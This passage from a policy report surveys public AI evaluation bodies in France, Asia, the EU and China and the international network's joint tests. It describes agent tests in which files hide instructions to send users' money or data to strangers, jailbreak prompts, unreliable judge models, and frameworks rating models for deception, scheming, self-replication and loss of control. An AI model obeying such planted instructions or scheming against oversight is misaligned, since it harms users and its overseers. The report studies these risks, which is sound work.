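Stronger open-weight models, many from Chinese companies and some from Chinese public laboratories, narrow the gap but usually come without their training data. Researchers can use a fully open model to find the cause of a failure, then check whether the failure also occurs in a stronger one. Otroshi Shahreza's comparison of Apertus with ten other models is a simple version of this.

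The Swiss team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Swissinfo reports that Apertus already uses a significant share of the country's public computing, and the project's community lead acknowledges that people disagree about that allocation. A bigger Apertus may not be the best use of that computing for safety research. The 6 million GPU-hours that trained the first large version would be enough for about 7,000 small experiments that each change one variable.

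## Testing networks made from universities and public laboratories

France, Singapore, South Korea and India gave the job of testing AI models to laboratories and universities they already funded, whereas Britain created a new organisation, UK AISI. Under the first arrangement, a coordinating office chooses the projects, deals with foreign governments and reports to ministers, while the laboratories do the work with their own staff and machines.

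A testing network made from universities and public laboratories is quick and cheap to set up, and the laboratories bring skills that take years to build. But their scientists already have other work, and the coordinating office may have no power to make them put it aside. If nobody carries out an important test, it can be hard to tell who was responsible for it.

### France's federation of four public bodies

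France announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an AI summit in Paris. It had agreed in May 2024 to help build an international network of such institutes. By July 2024, six of the ten signatory countries had named their institutes, but France had not, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA : la France a (enfin) son institut scientifique* (2025).

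The government created no new legal body. Its announcement, carried in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, named four main members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national metrology laboratory, which specialises in measurement
- PEReN, a data science unit that helps regulators examine online platforms

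INESIA's members work under the direction of the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which acts for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE). ANSSI was already part of the SGDSN, and the DGE already managed PEReN's administration and finances. Inria and LNE had agreed in 2024 to develop AI tests and the equipment to run them, so INESIA partly continued existing work under a new name.

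INESIA has no legal status, so its members employ the staff and hold the funds. It mainly gives advisory opinions. Its most experienced tester is LNE, which reports more than 15 years of work on measuring AI and over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems (LNE, 2025). Most of that experience must concern systems far weaker than current frontier models. LNE also sells testing and certification to companies, which would raise a question about its independence if a frontier developer became a large customer.

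A year after it opened, the institute published its first work plan, with eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) reports that the DGE holds quarterly meetings to keep members informed about the EU's AI Act, and that ANSSI and PEReN are building an open-source library for checking tools that claim to detect AI-generated text, images and sound. Viginum, the state service that watches for foreign interference online, is helping them. Another project will give evaluation tools to the 16 or more French regulators that enforce the AI Act.

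The most technical project is SEPIA, which ANSSI has led since 2025. ANSSI works on it with Inria, LNE, licensed security laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency. They are cataloguing known attacks on AI products and how to remedy them, and will then develop penetration tests for outside auditors to carry out. A university would have trouble bringing these organisations together and handling the classified side of the subject.

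INESIA's work on frontier models is less advanced. LeMagIT writes that outsiders generally have to accept developers' own assessments of how much their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. INESIA's members want to provide a counterweight. So far, they plan to identify the most relevant research, assess ways of reducing the risks and assemble test data, all of which comes before testing any particular model.

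On 17 July 2026, France and Germany agreed that INESIA and the German AI Safety and Security Institute would cooperate more closely and support the EU's AI Office. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that their declaration specified no projects or funding.

### Singapore, South Korea and India

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. Two state agencies had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. One of them, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also started Moonshot, an open-source program for testing language models. The university supplies researchers, and IMDA provides access to government and industry. IMDA is also responsible for helping Singapore's technology sector grow, which is in tension with its role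 in testing.

Singapore's tests concentrate on languages that American companies neglect. In one exercise IMDA brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries, who got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the developers' association Frontier Model Forum, cites this work, which suggests that companies read the Singapore research.

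South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a public research laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), and planned to grow it to about 30 staff. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies works with the institute. Some members, such as Naver, build their own models, so the institute has the same conflict of interest as NIST's consortium, except that ETRI's own employees do the testing.

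India's design is the loosest. In January 2025 the government announced an institute with its hub in the state-run IndiaAI Mission and its spokes at universities and technical institutes. The mission budgeted ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2% of its total of roughly ₹10,372 crore. The hub awards projects, so a spoke is in much the same position as any other grant holder. The first eight projects included methods for making a model forget part of its training data, at IIT Jodhpur, and a tool for auditing algorithms. The projects are useful, but none required testing a frontier model.

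| | France | Singapore | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating office | SGDSN and DGE | The university centre, with IMDA | The institute at ETRI | IndiaAI Mission |
| Who does the work | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN | Nanyang Technological University and IMDA | ETRI staff, with a consortium of 24 | Universities and technical institutes |
| Money | The members' own budgets | S$50M for the centre in 2022 | Through ETRI, which the state funds | ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI |
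| Staff | Employees of the four members | University and agency staff | About 30 planned | Project teams |
| Tools and tests | SEPIA attack catalogue; library for checking detectors | Moonshot; multilingual and agent tests | Variations and annotation in the joint tests | Tools for forgetting data, auditing and privacy |

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within a public IT agency. The institute also uses university research, and the National Institute of Informatics supplied *AnswerCarefully* for the joint tests described below. Australia took part in those tests before it had its own institute, using researchers from Data61, the computing arm of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Australian AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million in funding, opened in early 2026.

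### One model, three different scores

All of these institutes except India's belong to the international network that ten governments launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network has no laboratory. Its members have tested the same models and compared findings three times.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed models working as agents |
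| Languages | Up to 14 | Ten | Nine, for the leak and fraud tasks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading and general questions | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, plus cyber tests | Leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, an easy set of school mathematics problems. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American institute measured a score of 96.4% and the British 94.8%, but the Singaporean only 89.9%.

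The three teams exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its first result had put the model's error rate at about one problem in ten, when the true rate was closer to one in 26.

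A second disagreement, which was not caused by a bug, was over SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The score combines the share of right answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, while the others had given basic instructions.

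Which score to use depends on what someone wants to know. The American figure is closer to what the model can do, and the British one is closer to what a casual user might get. If a government had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed on the American figure and failed on the British one, and nobody could have explained why without seeing the prompts.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

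For the February 2025 exercise the members wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how 46 people shared the work:

1. Singapore chose prompts from three public datasets. They covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.
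2. The institutes translated them into nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.
3. Singapore ran every language through both models, and a third model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not.
4. Each institute had people mark the answers again in between one and three languages. Where the judge and a person disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

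On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Other languages scored at most 10 to 15 points below English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy prompts, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other, because the models would warn the user and then help anyway.

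The judge often missed this behaviour. In one prompt, someone says they have a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model recommended consulting a lawyer but also said that the hair needs its root and explained how to store it. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it.

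The judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, compared with 5% or less in English. An automatic comparison of languages would therefore have measured the judge's weaknesses along with the models'. This is a stronger reason for caution than LLM-jp's findings on GPT-4 as a grader, because here the judge's error varies with language, which is what is being compared.

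Translation also caused problems. Canada's team translated prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts were no longer requests for anything illegal. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them, but then part of any difference in results between languages will come from differences in the prompts.

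The figures rest on a single run per language and, for most languages, a small number of markers. The description of the models also gives both of them 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2, but Mistral's open-weight Large model of the time had 123 billion. An outsider repeating the test would need to know which model the institutes used, and the network's first exercise had shown that the exact version can matter.

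In that exercise, members also went beyond the multilingual work, putting more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts to models and running 40 hacking tasks with agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

### The 2025 agent tests

The third exercise was the largest, with 70 named contributors. Singapore led the tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Seah, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that few public tests for agents existed, so they had to adapt some questions written for chatbots. They turned prompts that asked how to do something harmful into instructions to do it, and wrote simulated tools for the agents so that no real money or data could move.

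The tasks were of three kinds. Some asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

France and Kenya contributed tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English answers, and France and South Korea repeated parts of the test with different settings. The collection contained about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools across nine languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

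The agents did badly compared with the earlier test of conversations, where the best results were about 99%. The larger agent, a closed commercial model, passed about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the smaller, open-weight one reached about 35%. The gap between the two tests is less alarming than it looks, because under Seah and colleagues' marking scheme an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools on a vague one. A pass rate of 35% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 65% of cases.

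Two judge models graded the agents this time. One model's grades differed from people's about 23% of the time and the other's about 28%, and in most languages the models were too lenient. English had only a small overall advantage, and it was not consistent across models and risks. Judge models with error rates that high can't establish which language is safer, but they might still be good enough to identify the tasks that a person should read first.

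The hacking tests, which Britain led, showed more clearly why laboratories get different results. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open models on public sets of hacking exercises. They started with the same settings, allowing ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed something different. Institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the transcripts.

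One of the models got worse as its answers became more random, while the other hardly changed, so using a single randomness setting for both would have misjudged the gap between them. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, partly because one model gave up early and the other used its extra tokens badly. A stronger model might have used them well, so testers should check the limit again for each new model.

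The transcripts also showed that the models had run into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A capable person could have worked around these bugs, but the scores probably still understate what the models could do. This is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a model seem less able to hack than it is, and only people who read the transcripts would notice the error.

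### What the institutes agreed in 2026

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, changed the network's name and made Britain its coordinator for 2026. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Most of the points resemble lessons from the three tests. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat them, read transcripts, state their uncertainty and consider other languages.

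The British and American institutes described the result differently. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists "consensus areas", while NIST (2026) called the consensus preliminary, said that it reflected much of US CAISI's own work and promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". This difference in tone has done no harm yet because the agreement covers principles that few scientists would dispute, but it would matter if members had to agree that a particular American model was unsafe.

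In July 2026 the network published a guide based on these discussions, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which gives a sensible answer to the problem of the three scores. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way, but it allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. It also says that evaluators should record every change they make to a prompt, check automatic marks against human ones on a representative sample, and ask whether automation is pushing them towards testing whatever a machine can easily score.

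The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It therefore fits the mathematics and reading tests of 2024 much better than the two later exercises. The members plan to turn to agents next, which is the right priority, since agents broke into Hugging Face the same month the guide appeared.

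Individual institutes took on some of the open questions. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA addresses limited resources. It advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and which result would change that decision, then to run a light test before a more resource-intensive one. The Canadian institute favours publishing aims and methods but withholding dangerous test data and details of successful jailbreaks. This is reasonable for a list of questions about pathogens, but it gives less guidance on the harder case in which the sensitive fact is that a certain company's model failed.

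### Europe's research network and the AI Office's contracts

The EU has funded cooperation between laboratories in two ways, first through a research grant. The grant gave about €7 million to the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a three-year network that started in September 2022 with 26 founding members. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, led the network. Its members worked on guarantees that a system will behave as expected, training systems without exposing private data, and human oversight of automated decisions.

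ELSA ran open competitions in which teams submitted methods and the network scored them on shared data, for example on spotting malware altered to avoid detection. The results are comparable because one laboratory scores every entry with the same code. But this depends on researchers submitting their own systems, and ELSA had no way to make a frontier developer take part. ELSA's topics also predate ChatGPT and suit cars, medical software and security products better than general-purpose models.

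The AI Office buys evaluations instead. In July 2025 it invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total. They covered chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, wider effects on society, and software for testing agents. The contracts average about €1.5 million each, several times the typical Alignment Project grant. Universities could bid together with companies and non-profits.

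Manipulation shows why the office needs outside help. Under the EU's code of practice, it is one of four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess, but it cannot be measured with a list of questions and answers. Researchers usually have to recruit people, ask for their opinions or choices, and let some of them talk to the model while others read ordinary text or talk to a person. They then measure what changed in each group, preferably again some weeks later. A cheaper method uses a second model to play the person, but a simulated person may be much easier or harder to persuade than a real one, and the joint tests give little reason to trust models as substitutes for human judgment.

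Universities have an advantage in running studies that must deceive people in a controlled way and tell them afterwards. They already have ethics committees, psychologists and experience with volunteers, and such studies need little computing. A technology company would find the deception and disclosure embarrassing, and a security agency might find them legally awkward.

A contractor has less freedom than an ELSA member. The AI Office chose the six subjects and decides whether to evaluate a company's model, so a team might design a good manipulation test and never learn how the models it was worried about performed. But the AI Office has the legal power to demand access, which no research network has. The office also runs tests itself, and was one of the three teams behind the 2025 hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

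### Unreleased models and unwelcome results

None of the joint tests is known to have involved an unreleased model. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public, and the members have not described any of the models in the agent exercise as unreleased. The British and American institutes test models before release, but under their own agreements with developers, and the results don't pass automatically to France or Kenya. The institutes in Singapore, South Korea and India are not known for pre-release testing. Japan may come closest, because its institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025.

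The network has also avoided embarrassing anyone by not saying which model got which safety score. The 2024 exercise named Llama, but it measured school mathematics and reading. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested for safety but not which one scored 73.7%. Seah and colleagues name none, so a company choosing a customer service agent can't find out which model passed 57% of the tasks and which passed 35%.

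There is a case for not naming the models. The institutes were testing their methods, and it would have been unfair to rank companies on single runs, disputed marking and buggy simulated computers. Naming the models might also have made developers less willing to help. But others can't repeat the test without knowing which models were used, and the members themselves later said evaluators should make their tests repeatable. The institutes could have sent the results to the developers, waited 30 working days, as the EU code does, and then published the names with all the caveats.

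Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, described the institutes' dilemma unusually openly at a press conference covered in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*. He thinks a public laboratory must have its own test methods, because otherwise developers won't find it worth talking to. He also wants "more intimate" relations with them, since evaluation needs information that only they have, such as a model's parameters. Both points are right, but they conflict, because better tests will find more faults, and a developer that shares its parameters voluntarily can stop.

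A federation like INESIA could spread this risk among its members. ANSSI and LNE could negotiate with developers and work under confidentiality, while Inria's university partners tested released models and published their findings. Developers could still punish France as a whole by withdrawing access, but it would be harder for them to do this to the AI Office, which can fine them.

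## Chinese state-backed laboratories that build and test models

The Swiss universities that built Apertus also tested it, and Japan's LLM-jp community has its own safety working group. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has a broader role, as it builds models, tests other developers' models and helps write China's national safety standards for all of them. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has a similar mix of roles.

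Chinese officials use the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. "AI safety" in their documents can mean protecting people from weapons or from systems that escape control, but it also covers political content that the Communist Party doesn't want models to produce. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary calls the Party's focus on such content unwavering.

### Who pays for the four bodies and who runs them

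The Shanghai laboratory opened in 2020 with city government backing. It trains the Intern models, called Shusheng in Chinese, and shares doctoral students with several universities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, used to run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, founded the AI company SenseTime.

In July 2026 the laboratory launched Shusheng-Duanyan, a platform meant to help scientists from the first hypothesis to the final experiment, according to TV Santiago's *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación* (2026). Zhou, the laboratory's director, said that academic committees set its scientific priorities and allocate its resources, and that it encourages risky proposals from young researchers. If the committees work as he describes, the laboratory's scientists have more control over what they study than those at the Turing Institute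 had in 2025.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, has the support of the science ministry and the Beijing city government. Its founding members included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. In 2021 it trained Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was one of the largest models of its time. It also runs FlagEval, a platform that scores language models, including those of companies that helped found it.

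The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 and looks like a professor's research group. Its dean is Zeng Yi, who has long worked on brain-inspired AI and ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute publishes tests and tools, such as a program for auditing the security of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Who funds the institute is unclear from public sources.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has no laboratory. Its Chinese name literally means "network", and its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Its members include the Shanghai laboratory, the BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CnAISDA appeared shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, after other countries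 had formed their network of safety institutes without China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

CnAISDA mainly represents Chinese experts abroad and at conferences. It hosted an official side event in Paris and, later that year, the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government backs it mostly because it wants a part in global discussions (*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). They also expect tension between that role and the government's more immediate wish for economic growth from AI.

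Outsiders can't judge how much funding the Shanghai laboratory or the BAAI would lose by annoying a ministry, city or company that funds it, because the breakdown of their income by source is much harder to find than the Turing Institute's.

### Advising the state

The committee TC260 writes China's main AI safety standards. In March 2026 it set up an AI safety working group chaired by Zhou, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety research group Concordia AI. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police ministry research institute and a state centre for evaluating information technology security. At the first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

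None of these leaders works for a company, which keeps commercial developers at some distance. But the chair's own laboratory trains models that the standards may cover, and it has published risk thresholds that the group could adopt. In NIST's consortium, by contrast, a government agency organises the groups, and companies that build models only contribute to them.

TC260 also wrote the state's general guidance on AI risks, which it has revised every year since 2024. Research institutes and companies helped with the latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and the internet regulator supervised it. The preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and raises the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed what people can predict and control. The first chapter gives innovation top priority.

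Laboratory staff help to explain this guidance to the public. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, called the move from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in a commentary for the regulator's website, according to China Daily. Regulators who worry about loss of control can therefore consult people who have tested for it, but those people have less reason to criticise guidance they helped to write or promote.

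### The Shanghai laboratory's risk tests

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The same month, the laboratory's Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*).

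For each danger, the testers consider where someone uses the model, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. In a cyberattack, these might be an agent with internet access, a criminal giving it orders, and skill at finding faults in software. The same skill is less dangerous in a model that is cut off from the internet.

The framework then sets two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones:

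- In the green zone, the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release.

Chen and colleagues found no model in the red zone. The table shows the models' results for six of the seven risks. The summary of results gives no zone for the seventh, collusion between AI agents.

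| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research that escapes human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |

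The biological and chemical result needs the most care because a written test can show that a model knows how to fix a failed experiment, but not whether it would enable an amateur to carry out an experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore said that stronger claims would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen. These tests were among the most sensitive parts of the work, and an outside group, Concordia AI, ran them, according to the acknowledgements in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

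The hacking result from the Shanghai tests was soon out of date. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models tested in Shanghai were older and weaker, so the break-in doesn't mean the testers were wrong, but a green rating is weak evidence about later models.

Most models had already crossed the yellow line for persuasion. If the line is in the right place, most developers should have tightened their safeguards, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether they did. If it is too low, it doesn't help anyone decide which models need attention first. The laboratory and Concordia AI set the lines themselves, and developers have no legal duty to respect them.

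The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The update covers five risks, but not collusion or biological and chemical weapons. It adds 17 difficult scenarios to PACEbench, the laboratory's hacking test, and introduces a method in which one side attacks a system while the other automatically finds and repairs the weaknesses. The testers report that layers of defences made models safer without reducing their core abilities.

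Testing such remedies is easier for a laboratory that trains models, because it has the engineers, the chips and models it can change. The laboratory's safety research group, AI45Lab, offers a public testing kit, which draws on more than 25 datasets, and a program for diagnosing why a model fails. Foreign researchers can therefore repeat many of the tests on open-weight models without contacting the laboratory in Shanghai.

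### Concordia AI's separate monitor

Concordia AI also runs its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from many companies on hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its risk index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring platform*, from Concordia AI, reports that in a year the highest index reached so far rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risks.

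These figures track the worst model to date, so they can never fall and can rise even when most models become safer. Comparing companies is more useful. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low in all four areas, while scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first and later fell in some areas.

Concordia AI, which has an office in Beijing, published results in which American models looked safer than Chinese ones while the two countries were competing over technology. This is good evidence that Chinese testers can publish some unflattering findings. But Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, and a state laboratory might have less freedom to publish such results.

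On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, then reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

Concordia AI also has conflicts of interest. It was the Shanghai laboratory's partner on the framework, and in November 2026 it published guidance on open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with Z.AI, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI. A developer that helps write such guidance is more likely to follow it, but also has a chance to keep out rules it would find expensive.

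### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing institute's main test collection, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider range of risks than the Shanghai framework. It divides AI safety into 94 types of risk, starting with seven basic areas and then adding robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, scientific research, social and environmental harms, catastrophic or existential risks, and eight industries. The team tested more than twenty leading models and found weaknesses in many areas, especially in agents that act on their own and in the use of AI for science.

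A collection this broad can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, and it suits an institute that advises on general policy. But an overall score can hide a serious failure. If a model scored perfectly on 93 of the 94 types and failed the last one completely, its simple average would still be about 99%, even if the last one was helping to make a biological weapon. The scores also don't determine which failures should delay a release, which the lines in the Shanghai framework are meant to do.

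The institute's researchers are better placed than the Shanghai laboratory's to criticise large commercial models because they have no leading language model of their own to protect. Eighteen of the benchmark paper's 21 authors also belong to Zeng's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which builds AI but concentrates on software modelled on the brain.

The laboratories cooperate with companies. Zeng co-led a World Internet Conference study that assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for AI risks. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax all had people who contributed to the study or belonged to the programme behind it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

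### The five tests of independence

The table applies the five tests to the two bodies that published these evaluations.

| Test | Shanghai laboratory | Beijing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | City government backing; the split of its income is unclear | Unclear |
| Agenda | Academic committees, by the director's account; the state's priorities are innovation and safety together | The dean and his research group |
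| Access | Full access to open-weight models; no known right to inspect closed ones | The same |
| Staff | Leaders with a background in industry; the laboratory trains its own models | Mostly university and academy researchers |
| Right to publish | Publishes methods, results and tools; rules for withholding results unknown | The same, and the report on 24 countries excludes military AI |

Supporters of the Shanghai arrangement can argue that people who train models know best how models fail. These researchers can check whether a dangerous skill appears early in training or whether a safeguard breaks something else. Companies may also tell them things they wouldn't tell a regulator.

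The argument about skill is stronger than the one about access. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so any competent group can examine their parameters. Closeness to a company would help with studying unreleased models, their training data or the company's own monitoring, but none of the published Shanghai results is known to depend on such access. Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. It relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

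Foreign closed models are harder to access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its models in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory could lose access to them at any time. The US Commerce Department also restricted American exports to the BAAI in March 2025. US CAISI is part of the same department, which makes joint testing with the BAAI unlikely.

The Shanghai laboratory has a conflict of interest because it benefits if its own models look safe, if Chinese AI succeeds, and if the thresholds are ones its models can meet. If it put a leading Chinese model in the red zone, it would be telling a national champion to stop work. There is no evidence that the laboratory has distorted a result, and its yellow ratings suggest that it doesn't declare everything safe. A red rating would best show its independence, but it had not given one to any model, Chinese or foreign, in the 2025 tests.

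### What outsiders can learn about limits on publication

The two research groups publish their methods in English, and the Shanghai laboratory's evaluation tables let readers compare models. CAICT, which tests models for the industry ministry, is more secretive and has published its results without naming the models, as the international network did. Its new benchmark, released in February 2026, includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. Its published results in 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of coding models.

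Readers can notice gaps like these because CAICT announced the full list of subjects first. They would not know if a laboratory ran a test and decided not to publish it, or if an official asked it to change a draft. It is also unknown whether Chinese laboratories test unreleased models for the government. Some gaps are likely because of the political side of *anquan*. A state laboratory would take a considerable risk by publishing a study on how censorship makes a model less truthful.

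Some of this uncertainty also exists outside China, as US CAISI's silence shows. But Congress can press CAISI to explain itself, while similar questions about a Chinese state laboratory are less likely to get a public answer.

### Western builders that test themselves

Other countries also have institutions that both build and test models, such as EPFL. In South Korea, ETRI develops language models and houses the national AI safety institute. In the United States, Ai2 builds the Olmo models and many of the tools researchers use to study them.

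The frontier developers have the most obvious conflict of interest, because they test their own products and then decide whether to release them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, so each was evaluating a competitor, as the Shanghai laboratory does when it tests Qwen or GPT. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were evaluating frontier risks, but called the external reviews "far from independent". It also found that Z.ai, a Chinese company, had shared more about its risk assessments than before.

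The Shanghai case is more serious than the Swiss or American public ones for two reasons. The Shanghai laboratory chairs the body that writes national AI safety standards, a role EPFL does not have. Its results also haven't had a tough outside check like the one Otroshi Shahreza at Idiap carried out on the Apertus team's results, with embarrassing findings. A university group in another country could do a similar check without China's permission, because the laboratory has released its testing kit and the weights of many Intern models. The group could run the laboratory's own tests on those models and publish the scores beside those for Qwen, Llama and Apertus.

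## Researchers' ties to the companies they study

Many university researchers who test a commercial model depend on its developer in some way, though few work for it full-time. The developer may pay a professor to work for it one day a week, sponsor an institute, give a team free use of its models or later hire the students who ran the tests. Such ties can affect which questions researchers ask and which models they leave out, even if nobody falsifies a result.

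| Tie | What it could change | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment | The professor avoids projects the company would dislike | Fewer critical papers about the employer's models than about its rivals' |
| Sponsorship of an institute | Managers hire for subjects that interest sponsors | Those subjects grow after a sponsor joins |
| Student funding | The student picks a thesis topic the company likes | Funded students choose different topics from their classmates |
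| Free model credits | The team tests the donor's models and no others | Papers without comparisons between developers |
| Hope of a job | Researchers hesitate to embarrass a likely employer | Critical papers come mostly from people with permanent posts |
| Publication clause | The company delays or blocks a result | Projects that end without a paper |

### Professors with two employers

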